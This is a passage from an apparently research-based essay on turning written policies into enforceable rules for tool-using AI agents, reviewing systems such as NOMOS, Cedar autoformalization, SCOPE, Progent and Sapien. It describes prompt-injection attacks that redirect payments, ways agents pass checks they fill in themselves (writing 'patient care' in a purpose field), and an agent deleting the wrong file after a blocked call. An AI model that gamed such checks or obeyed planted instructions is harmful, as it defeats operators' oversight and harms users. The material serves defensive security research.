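The email is the most awkward case, because an author who follows MCP's wording could reasonably mark an email tool as not destructive, and an operator who reads "destructive" as "irreversible" would then let the agent send messages without asking anyone. The author could warn the operator by setting `openWorldHint` to true, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* uses sending an email as an example of that annotation. But this helps only if the operator's rule checks both annotations.

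If the system deletes backups after 30 days, overwriting a file is reversible only during that time, but the annotation stays the same. An annotation also applies to the whole tool rather than to each call. A tool called `write_file` may create a new file in one call and replace an old one in the next, so its author should mark it as destructive. Users may then see a warning even when the agent creates a harmless new file. The author could solve this by splitting the tool into `create_file` and `replace_file`.

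Yao and colleagues' coding gives some idea of how often such doubts arise. Two language models separately examined the code of 366 tools and agreed on whether each was destructive 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. They agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.93, on how each tool asked for confirmation, which is more directly a fact about the code. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools and reached a joint decision on each. They were sure whether 56 were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had called an action destructive and the people thought it reversible or harmless. The coders had a written guide, so tool developers who rely on the protocol's one-line definition might well agree less often.

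These labels often have no effect. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect agents to tools, and in 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change how the software handled an ordinary call. They also paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in that group and found that 60.7% of the pairs required no human approval by default. If every application asked for approval unless the tool's author had marked it as safe, that figure would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to approve many more harmless calls. Among tools that an automatic search had flagged but that were not destructive, the share of pairs requiring approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

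The remaining 5.4% are tools that the coders judged destructive but their authors had declared read-only or non-destructive. Some of those authors probably made mistakes. Others may have followed the protocol's definition, under which sending a message can count as additive.

### Actions that no tool can express

If the clinic gives its agent no tool that can archive, overwrite or delete a record, nobody has to decide whether archiving is destructive. The model can't misuse such a tool, and the developer has nothing to label. She still has to decide which jobs the agent should do, but she would have to decide that anyway. Leaving out a tool can therefore remove a judgment instead of moving it to somebody else, which is good evidence against the conservation claim.

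Argument types can do the same on a smaller scale. If `record_observation` accepts weights only in kilograms, a later reader knows that "150" means 150 kilograms, though the agent may have converted the weight incorrectly.

This works only if no other tool offers a way round the restriction. The Model Context Protocol post notes that the risk of an email-search tool depends on which other tools the agent has. It cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Users often combine tools from several servers, so each tool's author may have made a reasonable decision without anyone having considered the combination. Whoever assembles the tools has to judge whether the combination is safe, because no single tool's annotations can settle that.

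Narrow tools also make some legitimate tasks impossible, but the MedAgentBench experiment doesn't measure what an operator loses by leaving a tool out. Its eight typed tools covered every endpoint in the original benchmark, so they should not have made whole kinds of task impossible. The success rate was still lower with typed tools (59%) than with raw requests (64%), a difference of about 15 tasks out of 300. It rose to 67% when checks were added to the typed tools.

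That loss depends on what people ask the agent to do. Suppose a patient has two records at the clinic because a clerk misspelt her name. The agent can read both, but it has no tool to merge them, so staff have to do it. The clinic could record the requests the agent could not carry out and count how many its staff went on to approve. If merging records came up often, the developer could add a tool for it, but would then have to decide whether merging is destructive. A general database tool would save the developer from writing a new tool for each such request, but it would also let the agent change prescriptions.

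## What is decided when a language model writes the rules or tests their conditions?

The hospital policy behind the MedAgentBench experiment has 88 rules, and Hong and colleagues wrote automatic checks for 23 of them by hand. An operator with a policy that long may prefer to have a language model write the rules. The operator could also leave a word such as "confidential" in the rule and ask a model whether it applies each time the agent makes a call. A model interprets the word in both cases, before the agent starts work in the first and while the agent is working in the second.

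### From a sentence to a rule

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a reference monitor. All three work for Corners, the company that built the compiler. They have published the rules it produced, but Corners has not released the code.

One sentence from an airline's policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", shows how the compiler works. An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses, and a language model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools it should restrict. The model cannot invent a condition. It has to choose from a vocabulary that people prepared in advance, with 34 conditions across three kinds of business. For this sentence it chooses `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. Because the model's choices vary, the compiler repeats this step five times and keeps the rules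 that most of the runs produce. Other programs check the candidates along the way, and the result is a short record:

```
type:       forbidden
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
tool:       update_reservation_flights
source:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

When the agent calls the tool, the monitor looks up the cabin class and blocks the call if the class is basic economy. The monitor takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent cannot satisfy a condition by claiming that the user approved something. The monitor needs no language model at this point and decides within microseconds.

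The model decides fairly little. It chooses which of the existing conditions a clause corresponds to and which tools the clause governs. People have already decided what the conditions are and how a program tests each one.

### What a checker can prove

Yu and colleagues took the written policies of an airline and a retailer from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and compiled them into rules. A language model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. Of these, 36.7% for the airline and 13.2% for the retailer named real tools but could not have worked as written, so the compiler repaired or rejected them.

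| Defect | Airline | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the user's confirmation for tools that only look things up | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on an argument that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |

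The retailer's policy, for example, requires the agent to establish the customer's identity at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. Because the rule also blocked the two tools that establish identity, no conversation could have got past that step. The checker caught the mistake by comparing the rule's list of tools with a table of the tools that satisfy each condition, without using the policy's text.

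After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped unstable candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A much larger model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model does not remove the need for checking. The checks examine rules one at a time, so they would pass two rules that each block the tool the other depends on.

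*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts rules in the Cedar policy language from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's software then rejects drafts that fail its checks. A draft can pass these checks without matching the English, so a second language model compares the two and sends its criticisms back to the first.

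A rule can pass every structural check and still reverse the policy. A telephone company's policy told agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". Yu and colleagues' compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time an agent should send one. They caught the error by replaying recorded conversations through the monitor. The monitor would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the benchmark had scored as successful.

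Replay can find errors this large with little effort. It is less useful for rules that are only occasionally wrong, because Yu and colleagues flag a rule for a given tool only if it refuses at least 90% of such calls. Replay also depends on the benchmark's scoring, which can count a conversation as successful even though the agent broke the policy.

### Does the condition mean what the clause meant?

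*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that formal rules are correct if they permit the same actions as the English policy. Nobody can check this directly. The English is ambiguous, so any automatic procedure for judging agreement will sometimes be wrong, even after somebody has defined words such as "sensitive" and "trusted". The paper suggests restricting how people may write policies, to make the comparison more reliable, and requiring translators to come with a limit on how far the rules can depart from the text. It presents both as open research problems.

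Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, can also compile English instructions into Datalog rules. They prove that it enforces the rules it receives, but they explicitly assume that those rules represent what the user intended and that the supplied facts describe events faithfully. The guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the rules permit.

The basic economy rule shows how a plausible translation can go wrong. The airline's policy stops basic economy customers from changing their flights, but another clause lets them move to a different cabin on the same flights. The agent makes both changes with `update_reservation_flights`, so the translated rule blocks both. Yu and colleagues examined a sample of the rule's refusals and found at least four in which the policy permitted the change.

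They discovered this only by going back to the policy. Their usual test compared the compiled rules with 16 handwritten rules for the same airline. The compiled rules refused 228 recorded calls, and the handwritten rules refused all of them too. But whoever wrote the handwritten rule had made the same mistake, applying the basic economy ban to every use of the tool. Agreement between two translations is weak evidence that either is right when both start from the same list of tools.

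This matters for the main result because Yu and colleagues used the handwritten rules to count violations. Among calls that changed a booking or an order, the violation rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The basic economy mistake barely affects these figures, since the airline's rate before enforcement would have been 63.5% without it.

The meaning of "confirmation" affects the violation rates much more. The airline's agents must list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. If an agent proposes two changes together and the customer says "yes" once, Yu and colleagues' rules allow the first change and treat the second as a violation, because each "yes" covers one change. If a "yes" instead covers everything the agent has just proposed, the airline's violation rate before enforcement drops from 66.3% to 36.8%,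 and the retailer's from 30.8% to 13.6%. Enforcement still reduces these lower rates, to 2.6% and 5.3%. But more than two-fifths of the airline's original violations, and more than half of the retailer's, depend on whether one "yes" can confirm several changes, which the word "confirmation" does not settle.

Yu and colleagues also had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 160 of these calls against the clauses that the handwritten rules were meant to cover. Its verdicts differed from the rules' in 77 cases. The model had the facts wrong in 30 of these, the rules had missed a violation in 3, and one case was unresolved. The other 43 were differences of interpretation: 24 were about whether one "yes" could cover several changes, and 19 were about whether the agent had described the change properly before asking. Interpretation therefore caused more disagreement than mistakes did, unlike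 in the document reviews, although this comparison was between a program and a model rather than between two people.

Even with a single change, it can be unclear whether the customer's "yes" still applies. In one conversation the customer agreed to a booking, the booking tool failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The monitor blocked the second attempt because, under its rule, the "yes" covered only the first. Yu and colleagues defend this because an agent that retries on its own may depart from what the customer approved. Many customers would probably say they had already agreed to the booking.

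Some clauses never become rules. The compiler proposed rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the retailer's 12. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail test, 21 were of two clauses that the compiler had missed. One of these clauses restricts where a refund may go. The finished rules do not show an operator that a clause is missing.

### Known payees and a legitimate bill

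Money transfers were a harder test for Yu and colleagues. AgentDojo's simulated bank has no written policy, so they wrote one that allowed payments only to known counterparties. They defined these as recipients whom the account holder has identified in the conversation or who already appear in the account's transaction history. Before the policy reached the compiler, they had therefore already replaced "known" with something a program could look up.

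The compiled rules stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but not every payment that an attacker caused. In one attack, a planted instruction told the agent to send the attacker money with a message containing the account number of someone who had recently shared a pizza with the user. The agent sometimes paid that person instead. In 8 of 288 test pairs, each combining a user's task with an attack, it sent money to a payee in the transaction history, for a total of $710. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 pairs and involved $41,250.

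The pizza companion was a "known counterparty" on any ordinary reading, so the failure did not really come from that term. The policy also prohibited changes that the account holder had not asked for in their own messages, which plainly includes these payments. But the program tested that clause by checking whether the user had named the recipient or the recipient appeared in the history, so any payment to a known payee counted as requested. For most other changes, a verb such as "update" or "pay" anywhere in the user's messages was enough.

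The same recipient rule blocked a payment that the user wanted. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the supplier's account number appeared only in that file. A person might well say that naming the bill identifies whom to pay. But Yu and colleagues' policy required the agent to show such a number to the account holder instead of sending money to it, so blocking the payment followed the policy's text. In a real bank the customer could then have approved the payment, but AgentDojo's users give a single instruction and can't reply.

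Yu and colleagues compared their monitor with Progent, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request. Both protected an agent running on Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
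| Progent, with automatic policies | 5.6 | 52.1 | 62.5 |
| NOMOS | 0.0 | 67.4 | 70.8 |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The requests did not name an account, so a policy written from them could not restrict the recipient, and the agent paid the account number that the attacker had planted. NOMOS blocked those payments along with the legitimate one. Progent's model must interpret what this user wants today, whereas whoever writes the fixed policy for NOMOS must anticipate what all users will want.

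The comparison comes from NOMOS's developers and covers only 16 banking tasks, too few to show a reliable difference in how many tasks are completed when there is no attack. They could test only Progent's automatic version, but they report that Progent's own developers reduced successful attacks to zero with handwritten policies.

The condition "named by the user" caused more trouble outside banking. In an office simulation, the program treated a file as named if its number appeared anywhere in the user's message, except in a date. One user's message contained a numbered list and asked the agent to delete file 11. The monitor blocked that deletion, and the agent deleted file 1 instead, which the monitor allowed because the list contained a "1".

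On Slack, the workplace messaging service, the rules cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users there often ask an agent to act on something it has to find by reading, such as a link to an article that a colleague has posted. An attacker's link reaches the agent the same way. The condition gives both links the same symbol, so the rule has to treat them alike. Yu and colleagues suggest that a different source of identification might separate them, but they did not test one.

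### How a program tests for "patient care"

The hospital's policy allows an agent to use health information only for patient care. Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rule for this clause blocks a call if both of these conditions hold:

```
context.arguments like "*\"purpose\":\"*" &&
!(context.arguments like "*\"purpose\":\"patient care\"*")
```

The first line checks whether the call's arguments include a field called `purpose`. The second checks whether the field's value is anything other than "patient care", in lower case. The rule therefore blocks a call with the purpose "research", but it also blocks one with "Patient care" or "treatment". It does not apply to tools that have no purpose field.

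The agent fills in this field itself, so an agent that looks up a celebrity's records out of curiosity can pass the check by writing "patient care". This weakness came from the check that Hong and colleagues wrote by hand, not from the language model. Mondl and colleagues followed that check, except that their version ignored capitalization. An honest agent might still find the field useful as a reminder. In the replays Mondl and colleagues ran, the rule fired twice.

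Several other clauses became similarly narrow tests. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a limit of 50 records per query, which Mondl and colleagues chose because legitimate queries in their recordings usually requested 10 or fewer. An agent may enter a request as urgent only if the user has asked for urgency, and a program checks this by searching the user's messages for expressions such as "right away". The policy tells the agent to ask whether a duplicate entry is intended, but the rule forbids duplicates, so a nurse who took a patient's pulse twice in one session and got 72 both times could not record the second reading.

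For many of these tests, most of the interpretation happens outside Cedar. A separate program reads the conversation and sets a field such as `user_specified_urgency` to true or false. Cedar's analyser can prove that the rules use the field consistently, but it cannot detect when the program misses a phrase such as "she's getting worse". Mondl and colleagues left out clauses that no such program could test, including those on summarizing records and not helping to identify anonymous patients.

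Mondl and colleagues then replayed Hong and colleagues' recorded runs through the new rules. With typed tools and handwritten checks in place, the agent had tried to write to the medical records in 86 of 300 ordinary runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of those runs. Mondl and colleagues say their blocking rates are high because their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten checks do.

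That explanation is partly right. The policy requires an agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before it writes anything, and the two rules for this fired more often than any others, 416 times each. If the agent had not asked, the policy required a refusal. A refusal in a replay also doesn't necessarily mean lost work, because a live agent can respond by asking the user, which a recorded one can't do. In Yu and colleagues' live tests, confirmation rules caused 61% of the airline refusals, yet the share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That rise could be due to chance, but the improvement was clearer when they counted only tasks that the agent completed in two, three or four repeated runs.

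But a single rule forbidding all writes would also have blocked all 86 runs, and that would not be good coverage of an 88-rule policy. Mondl and colleagues' rules also hardly distinguished ordinary users from hostile ones, blocking 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that attempted a write and all 99 of the adversarial ones across the three sets of tools. Because the experiment measured enforcement rather than usefulness, it does not identify which writes a doctor would have wanted. The blocking rate could therefore reflect excellent coverage, severe over-blocking, or some of each. To find out, researchers could run the agent live with a simulated clinician who answers requests for confirmation, and count how many appropriate entries reach the record.

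### Leaving the word in the rule

Norwood could keep the word "confidential" in its rule as a semantic predicate, a condition that a language model evaluates when the agent makes the call, instead of replacing it with a test for a label. The rule's logic would still be exact, but its result would depend on how the model reads the file, so Norwood would avoid deciding in advance what makes a file confidential. In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues allow this by letting policy authors connect classifiers to their Datalog rules "as an explicit design choice".

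Using a language model to test a rule's conditions gives up some of what makes a reference monitor attractive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to letting a language model make security decisions because the model has no precise specification that anyone could verify, and because attackers can write text designed to mislead it. If the model has to read a file to decide whether it is confidential, whoever wrote the file can try to influence the answer.

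How well such conditions work depends partly on how much each one asks. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, break a policy into narrow questions for a small model and combine the answers with ordinary code. One of their policies requires a customer-service agent to pass a conversation to a person when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A message that adds new information does not count. A simplified program for this policy might be:

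```
count = 0
for each customer message m:
    if repeats_request(m) and not adds_information(m):
        count = count + 1
correct = (hands_over(final_reply) == (count >= 3))
```

A small model evaluates `repeats_request`, `adds_information` and `hands_over`, which each have a short definition. Code selects the messages, does the counting and compares the total with three. A model given the whole policy would have to do all of this in one judgment.

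Mazza and Levi tested four policies. The table gives accuracy against human labels on a scale from 0 to 1, except in the last row, which shows how closely two sets of items overlap.

| Task | Small model, whole policy | Small model, SCOPE program | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a critic's verdict on a fitness message | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Check whether an agent handed over a conversation when it should | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
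| Check an agent's research plan | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Find the items on screen that a user means | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.5 reasoned at length before answering. Splitting the policy clearly helped the small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and rewriting the single prompt helped it much less. Stronger models gained less from the programs. On the fitness task, the search for a good program with Gemini 3.5 Flash ended with one that contained a single question, which suggests that the method partly compensates for what small models can't do in one step.

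An operator also gets a record of each answer instead of a single verdict on the whole policy, which makes it possible to find the definition that needs fixing. If the program wrongly decides that a customer has complained three times, the record shows which messages it counted, and somebody can rewrite the definition of `repeats_request`.

The verdicts were also more consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Mazza and Levi ran the screen-items task five times. When two open-weight models ran the program, between 5% and 7% of the answers changed at least once, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro working from the whole policy. The programs may not account for all of the difference, because the models were different and only the larger ones reasoned before answering.

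The policy still has to be interpreted while the program is being written, and here another language model does most of the interpreting. Mazza and Levi start with a small set of human-labelled examples. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the questions and the code, and invents new examples on which the program may depart from the policy. For each new example, one copy of the model proposes an answer and another applies the full policy without seeing that answer. Mazza and Levi keep the example only if the two answers agree. Adding these examples improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on three of the four tasks.

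This filter removes many bad labels, but it also tends to remove cases in the penumbra. If one copy classified Norwood's contractor as "outside the company" and the other did not, the filter would discard the example, but the finished program would still give an answer when the agent tried to send him a customer's account history. If both copies applied the same questionable interpretation, the filter would keep the example, and the program would learn that interpretation as the policy. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on how the labeling model interprets the policy.

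## How much judgment do enforced limits take away from the agent?

Yu and colleagues' compiled rules cut an airline agent's violations from 66.3% to 2.6%, so a monitor can prevent most breaches of the rules it enforces. But that figure doesn't measure how much the agent still has to decide for itself. Software around the model may block nearly every dangerous action and still leave the model with most of the difficult decisions.

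### Requirements, attacks and choices

Suppose Norwood gives its agent four written requirements. It must never email files outside the company, never refund more than $500, never close an account without a manager's recorded approval, and always treat complaints fairly. A program can enforce the first three, or 75% of the requirements. A security tester then lists 20 ways a hijacked agent could harm the company, and the program blocks 18 of them, or 90%. On an ordinary day, the agent makes 100 choices, and 80 of them are about how to answer a complaint. The program has no effect on those, so 80% of the choices still depend on what "fairly" means.

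These invented figures all describe the same agent under the same rules. In published work, Hong and colleagues measured the share of written requirements that a program could enforce, and *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of harmful action sequences that a set of rules excluded. Neither study measured the share of choices that still need interpretation, although that share bears most directly on whether formalization removes judgment.

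### Counting enforceable requirements

Hong and colleagues examined the policies of three agents. They left out requirements that the agent could not fulfil by its own behaviour, as well as sentences that only gave information. They then asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
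| τ²-bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple methods were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements: checking a tool call's inputs, restricting the format of the model's output, asking the user to confirm through a fixed step, and showing a prewritten message. The airline benchmark, for example, relied on the model to follow the rule against cancelling a flight the customer had already flown, when the cancellation tool could have checked. Only five requirements, all medical, needed a program to track the order of events or the flow of information.

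The fixed confirmation step removes some judgment outright. If the airline's website shows the customer a button marked "Confirm", nobody has to decide whether "fine, whatever" was an explicit yes. The airline has changed how customers give consent, so the recorded click counts as consent.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, classed about two-thirds of the same airline's requirements as procedural, a less encouraging figure. These include obtaining consent, summarizing a change and looking something up first, and the paper argues that a guard cannot check them if it reads only a tool call's arguments. The two counts differ largely because Hong and colleagues allowed the operator to add features such as confirmation steps, so the enforceable share depends on how much of the product the operator is willing to rebuild.

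The answer also depends on how researchers count mixed requirements. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, studied 73 conditions from the rules of a deployed credit agent. A fixed procedure could settle 49 of them, or 67%. Twenty of the other 24 are marked in the rule set as needing both a fixed check and judgment. Counting those 20 as checkable would raise the share to 95%.

Some conditions look more checkable than they are. One rule forbids the credit agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent fills it in itself, as it did with the hospital's `purpose` field. Rhodes asked four language models which conditions a fixed check could settle. On the credit agent's rules, each model wrongly classed between 29% and 71% of the judgment conditions as checkable, though these percentages rest on only 24 conditions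 and count the 20 mixed ones as judgment. The models also disagreed on 61% of the conditions drawn from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Deciding which requirements a program can enforce is therefore itself a classification step, and a model's answers need checking.

Hong and colleagues call their 74% a conservative lower bound because they may have overlooked some methods of enforcement, and a more skilled programmer might enforce requirements that they could not. This is reasonable for the 126 requirements they studied. However, they did not build checks for ten of the medical requirements they called enforceable, because these needed a medical expert's knowledge, such as which dosage units suit which drugs. A program could enforce a list of units once a pharmacist had written it, but the pharmacist would have to decide which units belong on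 it. Without those ten, the share is 66%.

The percentage also gives every requirement the same weight, so a rule about a car's fog lights counts as much as one that protects a patient's records.

### Why the policies were unusually precise

Hong and colleagues could test enforceability only on benchmarks with a policy precise enough to check. Before choosing their benchmarks, they reviewed 80 that test the safety or security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety or security requirements. In one of the 49, AgentHarm, the agent is supposed to refuse to help forge a passport, although it was never told to put safety before the user's request. Another 19 gave only goals with undefined terms, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Five were unclear.

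Only seven benchmarks included verifiable requirements, and two applied them only to particular tasks. The other five applied them to everything the agent did, and all five tested domain-specific agents, which do a fixed range of jobs with a limited set of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, which take on open-ended tasks with broad tools such as a browser or a shell, had such agent-wide rules.

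This is a strong selection effect. The airline and car policies came from the five benchmarks with verifiable agent-wide rules, so they were unusually suitable for enforcement. Hong and colleagues had to create the medical policy, and they got 50 requirements by asking GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules and another 38 from an automated hazard analysis. Although the request favoured precise rules, the medical policy had the lowest enforceable share of the three.

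They had first planned to infer the implicit rules of the other 20 domain-specific benchmarks from their scoring, but it was often inconsistent. In a benchmark for sales software, an agent was supposed to refuse the question "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" as a breach of privacy, but answer "After assessing recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" No sensible rule separates these questions, so somebody had to decide which response was right before anyone could formalize a rule.

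The 74% therefore doesn't apply to an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data", which would have counted as a goal with an undefined term. Hong and colleagues conclude that companies should prefer domain-specific agents when the risks are high. That seems sensible, since an airline can list everything its booking agent can do. But part of the benefit comes from giving the agent a smaller job rather than from using a better notation.

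Benchmarks may understate how often people write rules for general-purpose agents. Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that almost every set of instructions contained rules. The most common specific subject, checking the work before calling it done, appeared in 49.7% of repositories.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,361 such rules from 64 popular projects. For 83% of them, software could observe the relevant commands, connections or file contents. But only 26.4% of those, or about 22% of all rules, were complete as written. "Never push to main directly" is complete, because it names the command and the branch. "Run the full test suite before committing" requires someone to know which command runs the tests in that project. "Do not update dependencies without approval"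 depends on what has happened during the current task.

These figures suggest that fixed rules fit general-purpose agents much less well, but 22% is too low an estimate of what a program can enforce. Most of the incomplete rules needed facts about the project, which a programmer can often look up without much interpretation. For example, anyone on the project can say which command runs the tests, but it may be harder to agree on whether "looks fine to me" in a chat was approval.

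Zheng and colleagues have the agent fill in the missing details. It reads the project, works out which test command the instruction refers to, and writes a rule that blocks commits until that command has succeeded. The operating system's kernel enforces the rule, even if the agent tries to commit through a script. The agent still interprets "full test suite", but it does so once, in advance. Operators can also load their own rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken them. Zheng and colleagues claim safety guarantees only for the operators' rules. They treat the agent's rules as a way to help a cooperative agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

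### What a program could not enforce

Four kinds of requirement recurred among the 33 that Hong and colleagues judged unenforceable. Some concerned the agent's manner, such as a medical assistant having to remain neutral. Others forbade the agent to invent information, and others required it to follow steps in a certain order, such as asking a customer for personal details before trip details. The fourth kind needed common sense even though the policy seemed precise.

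Only some of these are problems of open texture. People may disagree about whether "this is a common treatment" is neutral, but they usually agree on whether the agent asked for a name before a destination. A program has trouble enforcing the order of questions because the agent asks them in conversation, where no tool call marks each step. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could enforce the order by giving each stage to a separate agent, but this would make the requirement stricter and mean redesigning the system.

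Hong and colleagues' example of common sense is the airline's rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". A program can detect when the agent calls the compensation tool, but someone has to judge whether the customer has asked. They suggest a more precise rule that blocks the tool until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation".

A passenger who writes "You left me in Denver overnight and I want my hotel paid for" has plainly asked for compensation, but the program would block it because her message lacks the required word. If the agent then told her to type that word, it would arguably be offering compensation proactively, which the original rule forbids. The word check also controls only the tool, so the agent could still promise her a voucher in conversation. Like the net-worth tests for "rich", the check replaces the original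 question, whether she asked for compensation, with a different one.

Hong and colleagues openly describe such changes as engineering decisions that weigh the burden of enforcement against the remaining risk. An operator who makes such a change should at least track its effects. *LEANGUARD* (2026) formalizes only the part of τ²-bench's policies that tools can enforce, in 45 rules for retail, airline and telephone companies. Two of the rules are stricter than the original text, and the study separately counts the calls they block. An operator who did the same could see how many refusals came from the policy and how many from its translation into rules.

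### The effect on ordinary work

Hong and colleagues ran the three agents with and without checks and found no sign that enforceable rules stopped the agents from doing their jobs.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records with typed tools, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

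The improvements for the car assistant and the medical agent were statistically significant, but the airline's could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks helped because a blocked agent received an error message explaining which requirement it had broken, and could try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly, as it would have without the checks.

The checks also reduced violations to zero, but this was guaranteed because the study counted only violations that the checks could detect and block. The runs without checks are more informative: on the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable requirement in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a 20% failure rate is still far too high for an airline.

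Another guard, ToolGuard, which checks tool calls with generated Python code, did worse when Kang and colleagues tested it on the same airline's tasks. They counted a task as completed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. With ToolGuard, GPT 5.4's completion rate rose from 46% to 52%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 72% to 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 44%. Of the 26 tasks that required a change to a booking, Sonnet completed 13 without the guard and 5 with it. Kang and colleagues were comparing ToolGuard with their own system, in which a second language model reads the whole conversation and advises the agent on what it has missed. All three agents completed more tasks with that system than with no guard.

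Enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful, but it can if the program lacks the information needed to recognize a legitimate request.

### A policy for one request

A general-purpose agent needs different limits for different tasks. It should be able to send money when the user asks it to refund a friend, but not when the user asks it to summarize an inbox. Sapien, a system developed mainly at Google, therefore has a language model write a policy for each request, as Progent does. The model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker can't influence the policy by planting instructions in an email.

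Sapien's policies can restrict the order of tool calls and make later calls depend on earlier results. Suppose a user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". In Sapien's notation, a policy could be:

```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(paid_me_last_week),
           amount    = PREDICATE(received_last_week))
```

The dot means "then", so the agent has to list the transactions before it can send money. `@past` saves the list under the name `past`. Each predicate is a short Python function, not shown here, that compares the recipient or amount with the saved list. The monitor tracks the agent's progress and blocks any call the policy doesn't allow next. Other symbols let the agent choose between steps, repeat them, or work on two parts of a task in any order.

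Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information to write a complete policy. If the user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the initial policy only lets the agent fetch the list. Once the agent has the list, the policy-writing model uses it to write the rest of the policy. This is reasonable because the user asked the agent to follow the list, but anyone who can edit the list can then influence the policy.

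Policies can also include scoped model checks, which are semantic predicates limited to one question about particular pieces of text. If the user asks the agent to summarize some notes and email the summary to Alice, ordinary code can require the agent to read the notes first and send one email, only to Alice. Code can't determine whether the email is a faithful summary, so the policy has a model compare it with the notes. An attacker who fools that model can change what Alice receives, but can't redirect the email to anyone else.

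### What the rules exclude after a hijack

Security researchers usually test an agent by planting malicious instructions and counting how often it obeys them. That count depends partly on how well the model resists the instructions, so it doesn't isolate the policy's effect. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

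They also assumed that every scoped model check gave the answer the attacker wanted. If an attacker could have influenced the text used to fill a gap in a policy, they treated the gap as allowing every tool. The initial policy still came from an honest model. The test therefore measured what the fixed parts of the rules excluded on their own.

For comparison, Tiffany and colleagues tested tool allowlists, in which a model chooses which tools the agent may use for each task but doesn't limit how the agent uses them. They tested these on AgentDojo, whose tasks are mostly short, and Toolathlon, whose tasks can take dozens of steps and draw on more than 600 tools.

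| Test | Attacks | Blocked by tool allowlists | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 for each model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 for each model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Sapien's advantage is largest where the attacker can misuse a tool that the task requires. An allowlist has to permit that tool for every purpose, while Sapien can restrict the recipient, the file or the order of steps.

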